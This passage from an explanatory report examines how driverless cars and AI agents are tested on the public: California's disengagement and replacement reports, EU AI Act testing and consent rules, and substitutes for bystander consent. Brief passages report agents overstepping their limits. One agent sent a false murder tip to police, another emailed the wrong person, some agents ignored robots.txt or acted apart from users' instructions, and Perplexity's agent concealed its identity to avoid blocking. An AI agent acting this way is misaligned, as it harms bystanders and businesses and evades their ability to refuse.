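| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 5 | 4 |
| Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists or turning cars | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Prevented crashes per million encounters | 50 | 2 |

Firm B's system comes close to crashing slightly less often per mile than Firm A's, and 25 times less often per encounter with somebody it could hit. Firm A still looks ten times better in a ranking because its drivers wait to take over until they are fairly sure the car is in trouble. Half of their takeovers prevent a crash. Firm B's drivers take over at the first sign of doubt, and 96 of their 100 takeovers are unnecessary.

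The real reports lacked the data needed to correct for this. They gave the type of road for each disengagement, but only a monthly total of miles for each car. If 80 of a company's 100 disengagements happened on city streets, a reader could not calculate the rate for city streets, because the reports did not show how many miles the company had driven on them.

A company could improve its disengagement figure by improving its software, but also by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting is dangerous because a car at 30 miles per hour travels 44 feet in a second, so a driver who waits one more second has that much less road in which to brake. It is unclear whether any company told its drivers to wait, but a safety measure should not reward doing so. Counting how often users interrupt an AI agent would create a similar temptation.

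Companies could also interpret the definition narrowly. If a driver took over because a cyclist swerved, the company could simulate the moment, conclude that the car would have avoided the cyclist, and decide that safety had not required the takeover. The DMV evidently saw this as a problem, because in 2025 it proposed that companies report disengagements regardless of what a simulation later showed. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) had already called the count "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

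The California DMV warned that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people still used them that way. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first among 29 companies, with 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520. Less than three years later, Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The ranking could not have revealed what went wrong, because miles per disengagement doesn't measure how a car behaves after a collision or how candidly a company reports one. The ranking also wasn't a forecast, and Cruise's software and operations had changed in the meantime.

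Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, noted that the delivery-robot company Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and thought this did not inspire confidence in a planned robotaxi. The change was too large to be chance, since at its 2024 rate Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in the 157,561 miles it drove in 2025, and it had 244. But new software, busier streets or more cautious drivers could each have caused the increase, and only new software would necessarily reflect on the technology.

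### Why nobody can simply count deaths

Deaths are a better measure of danger than disengagements, but they are so rare that a test may have none even if the car is much worse than a human driver. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the death rate could still be after a test with no deaths. If an event has not happened in n trials, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

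The rule follows from a short calculation:

1. Let p be the chance of the event in one trial. The chance that it does not happen in that trial is 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
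5. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applies this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile driven as a trial. Americans had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is the n for which 3/n equals 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

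A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 when the event has happened once. Driving that far would show only that the car was no worse than human drivers, and it would take far longer to show that it was somewhat better.

California's test miles are far too few to compare the cars' death rate with that of human drivers. If nobody had died in the 9 million miles of the last reporting year, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 33 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver across all the places it operates. Even zero deaths over that distance would only have ruled out rates above about 1.8 per 100 million miles.

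The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. If a company drove its 275 million miles on empty motorways, it would have proved little about its safety on city streets. Companies also change their software often, so a company that wants to count miles driven with an older version has to argue that the new one is at least as safe on the same kinds of road.

A company can assess safety in fewer miles by counting events that happen more often. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, a company would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Disengagements are more frequent still, which partly explains their appeal. Nuro's 244 in a year were plenty for detecting a change. But a change was hard to interpret because nobody had established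 how many disengagements corresponded to one crash, and the number would differ between companies.

### How the DMV changed its mind

In April 2025 the California DMV planned to keep the reports and make them stricter. Companies would have filed them monthly, using standard categories that separated, for example, abnormal behaviour by the driving system from a takeover that the test driver merely thought appropriate. They would have had to report every switch out of autonomous mode except those that were part of a planned test or happened at the geographic edge of the area the car was designed for. The DMV thought the reports could help it identify situations that were difficult for the cars. It intended to use them in discussions with companies and when reviewing applications for driverless testing.

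The industry was united against the expansion. Companies argued that test drivers often switch the system off for routine or discretionary reasons, and that reports on system failures and stranded cars would cover similar events more closely tied to safety. The California DMV dropped the disengagement reports in a revised draft that December, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, and left them out of the final rules. In its statement of reasons, the DMV concluded that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

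Part of that reasoning is weak. The DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, but the legal text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. The objection about routine takeovers therefore applies better to the expanded reports the DMV had proposed in April than to the ones companies had been filing. Some companies may have reported precautionary takeovers anyway, but a clearer definition could have fixed that.

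The DMV's argument was stronger for driverless cars. A measure based on drivers taking over becomes less useful as more testing happens without drivers, and reports of stranded cars cover that testing.

### What replaced the reports

The new rules have five kinds of report, and the permit determines which ones a company must file.

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
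|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Vehicle immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | By federal deadlines | By federal deadlines | By federal deadlines |

Unlike Level 4 and 5 cars, a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over when prompted. California's data must now include deployed cars, which were the largest omission in the old system. Crash reports follow the federal format, and California will keep requiring them even if the federal government stops.

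A company must report each system failure, meaning each time a person takes over because a malfunction prevents the car from driving reliably. During tests with a safety driver, it reports the time, place and cause, and the California DMV can demand sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds. The company must report a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. The DMV had wanted the same rule for disengagements.

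But the company still has to decide whether there was a failure. Suppose the driver takes over when the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist. The event clearly counts if a sensor had stopped working, but if every part worked as designed and the software made a poor decision, the company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The definition includes degraded performance, so the DMV could reject that argument, but only if it learned of the event.

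An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on railway tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck close together.

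San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, saw loopholes in the December draft's definition. It feared that companies would decide for themselves which lanes were "active". It also commented that a car waiting 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help might not count as unable to continue. The adopted text fixed neither problem. If advice from remote staff was enough to get the cars moving, many of the 1,593 lengthy stops during the San Francisco blackout might never have appeared in these reports.

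**Hard braking.** A company must report braking that meets all of these conditions:

- the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 miles per hour);
- it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second;
- it is driving itself on a public road where the limit is at least 35 miles per hour.

The California DMV based its original threshold partly on research that linked hard braking by human drivers to crashes, including a review of cars in urban areas. It then excluded slower roads, reasoning that sudden braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds and that too many reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. SFMTA objected that virtually no roads in San Francisco have speed limits high enough for the rule to apply, although more driverless cars had operated there than anywhere else in the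 state. The rule therefore excludes most of the streets where a car might brake for a pedestrian.

Hard braking, like a disengagement, is ambiguous, because a car may rightly stop sharply for a child running into the road or wrongly do so for a shadow. To help distinguish such cases, the report lists the type of object the system registered, with "no recognized object" as one option. The DMV had also wanted a full account of what caused each event, but it dropped that requirement because companies would have had to review the events by hand.

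**Miles travelled.** Companies report how far each test car drives itself, separately for tests with and without a driver. SFMTA asked for the miles in each county and large city so that it could compare safety in different surroundings. The DMV did not adopt the idea, so the new reports repeat a flaw of the old ones. Companies conducting tests must give the location of every system failure to four decimal places of latitude and longitude (within about 11 metres), but they do not have to report how many miles they drove in each city, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate for San Francisco.

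### The case for the old reports

The disengagement reports were the only regular public record of how much each company tested and how often its cars needed help. Critics of driverless cars said in a statement about the 2017 reports, carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology". The record was incomplete, since only nine of the twenty companies that had to file that year gave specific reasons for their failures, but without the rule there might have been no regular public record at all.

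The reports also let readers without access to a company's own data see whether its miles per disengagement were rising, and ask for an explanation when the figure fell, as Nuro's did. Waymo's rose from 5,596 in 2017 to about 11,000 in 2018 and nearly 30,000 in 2020. Changes in roads or reporting may account for some of that improvement, but probably not for all of a fivefold increase in three years.

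Precautionary takeovers were informative too. If trained drivers repeatedly take over at the same kind of junction, they probably distrust the car there, even if it would have handled the junction safely every time. The new reports leave out those takeovers unless there was also a system failure. The DMV's April 2025 proposal would have kept them in a separate category, so readers could exclude them when counting failures. If those reports had also given mileage for each type of road, they would have addressed much of the criticism of miles per disengagement, though drivers would still have had a reason to take over late.

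The change also interrupted the record. The last disengagement reports cover testing up to 30 November 2025, and most of the new reporting during tests became compulsory only in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. For almost nine months, companies had to report crashes during tests but apparently not the miles they drove. Any crash rate for that period will depend on whatever mileage the companies choose to publish.

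## What does European law require of AI tests in real-world conditions?

A company that tests a high-risk AI system on people in the European Union needs an approved plan, participants' informed consent and a way to reverse the system's decisions. These rules apply only in certain sensitive fields and before the system reaches the market, so most rollouts of AI agents fall outside them. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI covers many more agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks this duty also protects people who get a call from somebody else's agent.

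### What counts as a test

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include employment, education, biometrics and access to certain services. Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws, such as those on medical devices and vehicles.

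The provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements before releasing it. The Act makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system complies. If the provider follows the testing rules, the law does not treat the test as a release, so the provider can test the system on real people before it fully complies.

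### How a company gets permission

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets out the procedure:

1. The company writes a testing plan that covers the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.
2. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible, in the country where the test will take place.
3. The authority decides. If it does not answer within 30 days, the law treats the plan as approved, except in countries whose own law does not recognise approval by silence.
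4. The company registers the test in an EU database under a unique identification number.
5. It runs the test for no longer than necessary, and for six months at most. It can add up to six more by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why.
6. It tells the authority the final outcome.

Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. That condition suits software that ranks job applicants, because an employer can ignore the ranking, but it suits agents less well because they can take actions that can't be undone. OpenAI's Operator, for example, sent an email to the wrong person.

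The authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning. Under Article 76, it can also suspend the test, end it or order changes if it learns, including from a third party, of a serious incident or a breach of the test's conditions. A restaurant harmed by a test could therefore complain to the authority, if the restaurant knew about the test.

Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants. It also doesn't require the authority to weigh the risks against the expected benefits, as an American ethics board must. Any ethics review required by other laws still applies, so a university might need both the authority's approval and ethics approval.

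### Consent and the police exception

Participants must agree before the test begins. Under Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the company must first explain:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test and how long the person will take part;
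- the right to refuse, or to leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it;
- how to ask for a decision by the system to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

The company must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Anyone who withdraws can have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently. The list includes inconvenience but not risk, although the Act's definition of informed consent, quoted in Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, covers everything relevant to the decision to participate, which should include the risks.

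The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, when asking people would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the participants, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. For example, a police force testing software that looks for suspects in recorded footage would presumably have to avoid acting on a match. American ethics boards, by contrast, can waive consent for many kinds of minimal-risk research.

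The company also registers police tests in a non-public section of the database, and the authority can approve them by not responding. A test could therefore go ahead without consent, public notice or an explicit official decision. People would then have to rely mainly on the ban on negative effects and on data protection law.

### Incidents and liability

A company must report any serious incident it identifies during a test. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the company generally has up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or an infrastructure failure. It must also reduce the danger at once, or suspend or end the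 test.

These deadlines would not have helped much in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took 72 days to notice its agent's false murder tip. A tip that went to spam probably wouldn't count as a serious incident anyway. The company reports incidents to the authorities, and Article 60 does not require it to tell the people affected. For most high-risk agents built on the provider's own model, the report goes to the AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, which passes the information to a national authority.

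The provider is liable for any damage it causes during a test, whether or not the injured person was a participant. But Article 60 relies on existing European and national liability law and creates no new right to compensation. Some countries make it difficult to recover purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost income from an empty table.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) widened the testing rules and delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

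An amendment extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. It also added *Article 60a* for products under Section B, which include vehicles, aircraft and now machinery. The Commission's proposal for the amendment, available from the Council of the EU, describes wider testing as a benefit to industries such as car making.

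Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow such tests. A country that does must adopt its own framework, including Article 60's rules on consent, time limits, incidents and liability. The framework need not require registration or reversible decisions. Leaving out reversibility is understandable, because a car's decision to brake cannot be undone. But without registration, regulators elsewhere may find it harder to learn about a test. The company and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence should not count as approval.

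The table shows which rules apply in December 2026.

| Rule | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|
| Testing and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Tests of vehicles and similar products (Article 60a) | Only where a country adopts a framework |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | No, from 2 December 2027 |
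| Main duties for high-risk products in Annex I | No, from 2 August 2028 |

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for the general duty to report serious incidents. But Article 60 has its own reporting requirement, so a company running a test today should probably already be reporting them.

Because of the delay, a company currently faces fewer obligations under the Act if it releases software that ranks job applicants than if it tests the software under Article 60. The high-risk duties will not apply to such software until December 2027, and software already on the market by then will remain exempt unless its design changes significantly. A company therefore gains little for now by applying to test first.

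### Why most agent rollouts fall outside

Article 60 covers testing before release. The first stage of a commercial rollout is normally a release, even if it reaches only 1% of customers and is free. The 10,000 people who first receive the booking agent would therefore be customers rather than test participants, and Article 60 would not cover any later A/B test either.

Most booking agents would not be high-risk either. Classification depends heavily on what the provider intends the system to do, as Gowling WLG explains in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*. The table applies that test to several versions of the agent.

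| Intended task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Reserving restaurant tables or arranging repairs | No |
| Making a medical appointment that the user has chosen | Probably not |
| Supplying details to a system that ranks emergency patients | Probably, as part of that system |
| Choosing which job applicants get an interview | Yes |

The third answer follows from the Commission's draft guidelines, which treat an agent and the decision-making system it supplies with data as a single system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox points out that having a person approve each decision would not change the classification.

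Even for the agent that chooses job applicants, the company could use Article 60 only before release. It could test the agent on consenting people for up to a year, but once the high-risk duties apply, the agent would have to meet them all before the company offered it to its first 1% of customers.

The Act does not say whether a company can use the Article 60 procedure for a system that isn't high-risk. A cautious developer of a restaurant-booking agent therefore has no clear way to ask for approval, except perhaps through a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox operating by August 2027.

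### Is a bystander a "subject"?

The consent rules protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as natural persons who participate in real-world testing. A restaurant cannot be a subject because it is not a natural person. The employee who answers the phone might be one, but the Act does not explain what "participate" means.

The police exception suggests a broad meaning of "subject". The exception would be almost pointless if only people who had knowingly signed up were subjects, since they could give their consent. On this reading, a company running an Article 60 test would need the employee's documented consent before the agent began its task. Few companies would attempt this in a test as large as the booking agent's first stage, which involved 420,000 contacts.

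Article 60a suggests a narrower meaning of "subject". It applies the consent rules to vehicles, and if every pedestrian near a test car were a subject who had to consent, nobody could test a car on an ordinary street.

A court could reconcile the two by counting people whom the system assesses or deals with directly, but not those who are merely nearby. The employee would then have a better claim than the pedestrian, because the agent talks to the employee and may record the conversation. The Commission could also clarify this in the detailed rules that Article 60 requires it to make for testing plans.

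### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that deal with people other than their users, and give "making bookings" as an example.

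The restaurant employee should therefore learn at the start of the call that the caller is an AI. Under the guidelines, the agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with a person, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This includes contact with people who represent a company.

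The requirement to name the user has a weaker legal basis than the requirement to disclose the AI, because Article 50 mentions only the AI. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, noted that the guidelines go further than the Act on agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

Breaching the basic transparency duty can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The exception for obviously artificial systems applies only when there is "almost no doubt left", as Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains, so providers have little room to argue that a convincing voice qualifies.

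But the employee learns only that the caller is an AI, not that the company is testing it, and gains no right to stop further calls. An agent that books through a website may not have to disclose anything, because the disclosure duty does not cover exchanges between machines if no person is meant to see the result.

Researchers have an exemption for systems they develop and use solely for science. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A university in the EU that repeated the Zurich experiment on Reddit might therefore not have to disclose the AI under Article 50. Research ethics standards and data protection law would still apply.

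### Too heavy, or too easy to approve?

The procedure may be too burdensome for agents that deal with many people. Giving each participant a dated consent form is manageable with 200 job applicants but much harder with thousands of callers. The time limit could also be too short for some projects, though regulators can relax it inside a sandbox. SmartSantander, a smart-city trial in Spain, ran for four years. Article 60 also doesn't say which changes to a system need new approval. California lists such changes for driverless cars, but a European developer that updates its agent every few weeks would have to guess whether the approved plan still covered it.

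An understaffed authority could approve a dangerous test by failing to read the plan in time. Companies might also choose countries that accept approval by silence, much as Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona. But a deadline stops an authority from blocking a test by ignoring it, and the authority can still inspect or stop the test later. Approval by silence seems acceptable when everyone affected has consented and the decisions are reversible. It is hardest to defend for police tests, where participants may not have been asked to consent.

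Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that the rules started on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether any company has registered a test since then. Under Article 71, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see a registration unless the company agrees to make it public. Participants receive their test's identification number but may have no way to look it up.

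## What can replace consent when bystanders cannot be asked?

No single arrangement can replace a bystander's consent, because consent serves several purposes. Limits on risk, outside review and compensation can protect people who were never asked and hold testers to account. But only a real chance to refuse lets people control whether they take part. In 2026 banks and large websites had that chance far more often than individuals did.

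### What consent is for

Consent protects people from harm because those who know the risks of a test can decline to take part. It also respects their control over their own lives, which matters even when a test is harmless. A homeowner can object to a stranger using their garden for an afternoon, even if the stranger leaves it tidy. Consent also keeps researchers accountable, because they have to explain their plans to people who can refuse.

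Protection is the easiest of these to provide without consent. A good reviewer can often judge the risks better than a participant, since few people can tell how likely an agent is to email the wrong person. Published results, inspections and penalties can keep testers accountable. Control is harder to replace, because an expert who decides that a phone call is safe still can't decide whether a restaurant owner wants to receive it.

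### Borrowing from medicine

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, point out that even during the COVID-19 pandemic nobody proposed testing a vaccine's safety by releasing it to an unsuspecting public. Yet companies test driverless cars and social media algorithms in much that way. The paper would borrow three rules from medical research:

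- Tell people that they are in an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- Keep existing safeguards working during the test, as doctors must keep giving trial patients the standard treatment.
- Report harmful events, and perhaps stop the test when they pass an agreed limit.

The rule on consent is hard to apply to tests on public roads. Millar and Heppner count pedestrians as subjects of a driverless-car test, but they do not explain how a pedestrian could opt out.

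The other two rules can be applied without asking bystanders. One is to keep existing safeguards on during testing. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a Volvo with its own collision detection and emergency braking, which Uber had disabled to reduce erratic behaviour. A researcher at an insurers' safety institute thought the Volvo system might have prevented the death. The same rule would have helped at AISI, which had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

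Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats introducing any technology that people have little experience operating as a social experiment. Van de Poel rejects individual consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable, because it may be impossible to identify everyone affected and the information they would need may not exist yet. Citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, van de Poel adds that requiring consent would give each person a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain.

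The objection about vetoes is weaker for many agents than for a nuclear power station, which cannot exempt one unwilling neighbour. A company testing a booking agent can skip a restaurant that objects. If one in 10,000 of the 420,000 calls in its first stage met an objection, the company would lose 42 calls and the test would continue. However, it is difficult to find out who objects before calling them.

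Van de Poel lists 16 conditions to use in place of consent. Four concern people's choices: people know about the experiment, can influence how it runs, and can withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body approves it. Because a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, van de Poel also asks for extra protection for the vulnerable, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

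Another condition is that the experimenters have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The test in which an agent sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably have failed this condition, since the experimenters could have run the agent on saved copies of web pages. The condition on withdrawal has the same gap as Millar and Heppner's opt-out, because people cannot withdraw from a street they need to cross.

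### When is it fair to impose a small risk?

Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk without asking them. Hansson argues that this can be acceptable because the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers may endanger one another because each gets to drive, and even people who never drive receive deliveries and may need an ambulance.

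A restaurant that gains customers from an agent's calls could be in a similar position, but the Philadelphia detectives gained nothing from a test that invented tasks for random web pages. The benefit should come from the activity that creates the risk and should reach the people who bear it. It isn't enough that everyone may eventually benefit from better AI, because that argument would justify almost any test.

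Contractualist philosophers, following T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an action. Johann Frick defends a version that looks at each person's prospects in advance, before anybody knows who will be unlucky. Here is how that might work for a restaurant, with invented figures:

1. One call in 1,000 leaves the restaurant with an empty table, which costs it $100. That averages 10 cents a call.
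2. Answering takes a minute of staff time, worth about 30 cents, so the average cost is 40 cents a call.
3. One call in ten brings a booking the restaurant would not otherwise have had, with a profit of $10. The average gain is $1 a call.
4. The restaurant comes out ahead by 60 cents a call, so it could accept the practice in advance.

Critics of this approach object that an average obscures the harm to the person who loses most. If an agent cancels a patient's appointment, that patient may suffer badly, even if the typical patient gains a little convenience.

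The calculation depends on the failure rate, which the company may be running the test to find out. If the agent actually fails once in 20 calls, the average cost rises to $5.30 and the restaurant should refuse. The argument therefore supports calling strangers only after trials with willing businesses have shown that the failure rate is low enough.

### Is liability enough?

The opposing view is that people face many risks in ordinary life without consenting to them, and the law handles this by making people pay for the damage they cause. A human assistant may phone a restaurant without its prior consent and book the wrong evening, and nobody calls that an experiment. If companies had to pay for their agents' mistakes, they would have a reason to be careful even without review by a committee.

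In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out the conditions under which liability controls risk better than regulation. Liability tends to work well when the company understands the risk better than a regulator would, can afford to pay for the harm, and is likely to face a claim. A large AI developer may well meet the first two conditions. But few restaurants would sue over a $100 table, and many would never learn that an agent had caused the mistake. At $100 each, the 420 mistakes in the booking agent's first stage would cost restaurants $42,000. If one restaurant in 20 obtained compensation, the company would pay $2,100 and the restaurants would bear the remaining $39,900.

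It is also unclear who would have to pay. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that there is little or no case law on responsibility for an agent's actions (Smith, 2026). The court left open whether a developer could be liable in tort, the civil law of wrongful harm.

Even customers cannot be sure whether they will bear losses caused by AI agents. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America has restricted agents while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise. California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). A bystander, who has no contract with anyone involved, may find it even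 harder to recover a loss.

### Substitutes and how they have worked

The table compares seven arrangements that could do part of consent's work.

| Substitute | What it mainly protects | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Accountability | People who do not see the notice or cannot avoid the test |
| Disclosure at first contact | Control, if the person can then refuse | People the agent affects without speaking to them |
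| Opt-out | Control | People who do not know that they can opt out |
| A gatekeeper's permission | The interests of a group | Members who disagree with the gatekeeper |
| Community consultation | Local interests | People who do not take part |
| Elected approval | Accountability | Outvoted minorities and people who live elsewhere |
| Compensation | Money, after the harm | People who cannot trace their loss to the test |

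Notice alone does not stop a test. For example, California let driverless cars expand in San Francisco despite the city's objections. Notice suits a test that happens in a particular place, but when an agent may contact any business in the country, there is no single local community to notify.

Disclosure at first contact, which EU law now requires of many agents, changes what people do. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Some of those customers may have turned down an offer that would have suited them, since undisclosed chatbots sold as well as skilled staff. Still, the result shows that people use the information to refuse, and that a company has a strong commercial reason not to disclose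 it voluntarily.

The best-known opt-out is the United States' Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003. One registration covers telemarketers generally, whereas Google's opt-out covers only Google. In a Harris poll within months of the launch, 92% of people who had registered said they received fewer calls. But an opt-out mainly restrains companies that intend to obey it. Fraudulent callers ignore the registry, and agents often ignore a website's robots.txt file.

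When trials randomly assign whole villages, schools or hospitals to a treatment, individuals often cannot avoid taking part. The Ottawa Statement, ethical guidelines from 2012, tells researchers to get permission from a **gatekeeper**, someone with legitimate authority, when such a trial may substantially affect the group's interests. That permission does not count as consent on behalf of the members, so where individual consent is required, researchers must still get it or obtain a waiver from an ethics board.

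On Reddit, a refusal by the moderators would have protected people the Zurich researchers did not intend to ask for consent. A restaurant owner could similarly decide whether staff should take agents' calls, though a waiter might object to being recorded even if the owner agrees.

In the United States, researchers running emergency medicine trials must consult the community when patients cannot consent. In a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme, which began in 2003, residents could refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet. That helped only those who had heard of the trial and were willing to wear one every day. Consultation is perhaps more useful for improving a plan than for obtaining permission. The AI Village's organisers might have avoided sending hundreds of unwanted messages by first asking ten charities whether they wanted email from experimental agents.

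In 2016, the Florida Keys held a non-binding referendum on whether the company Oxitec should run a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes. About 58% of voters across the county supported the trial, but about 65% of those in Key Haven, the proposed site, opposed it. This is the danger van de Poel had in mind, since most of the supporters would not have lived beside the test. Oxitec eventually released its mosquitoes elsewhere in the Keys, so the local vote may have had some influence. It is hard to say which voters should decide on the testing of an agent that contacts people in hundreds of towns.

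Compensation works better when injured people do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Since 1988 a US programme has paid more than $5 billion on that basis to people injured by certain vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. A similar fund for the booking agent would need 10 cents a contact to cover all 420 mistakes at $100 each. The money would not give the restaurants a choice about taking part, and they could claim it only if they knew that an agent had made the booking.

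### Banks that block agents

A business can refuse in advance by blocking agents, without relying on the developer's goodwill. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab blocked the agents.

Some customers had given AI agents their login details. Banks typically flagged and blocked the resulting transactions, according to a person in the industry quoted in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The banks could not treat these transactions as unauthorised, because the customers had shared their passwords. Some agents also reportedly seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, though Morgan Stanley had seen no such case.

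The banks also have a commercial reason to block agents. Albu cites an economist's warning that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average American current account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. A bank that blocks an agent may therefore protect a customer from a rogue payment while also keeping them from earning more interest.

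Some of the restrictions are narrower than a ban. Citigroup lets customers give certain outside providers read-only access to account information. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. These limits address the risk of a bad payment while still letting customers use an agent for some tasks, so they are easier to justify on the customers' behalf than a ban.

It is too early to know how well the blocks work. Schwab's chief executive receives a daily count of blocked agents and says the number is small, but the count cannot include agents that got in by looking exactly like the customer. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers say the growing use of agents in financial transactions could test the limits of existing consumer protection laws and lead to litigation.

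### Amazon's attempt to refuse

Amazon tried to refuse a shopping agent and lost, at least for now. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that its AI products could not use the store. Identifying itself to websites would have made the agent easy to block, and Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

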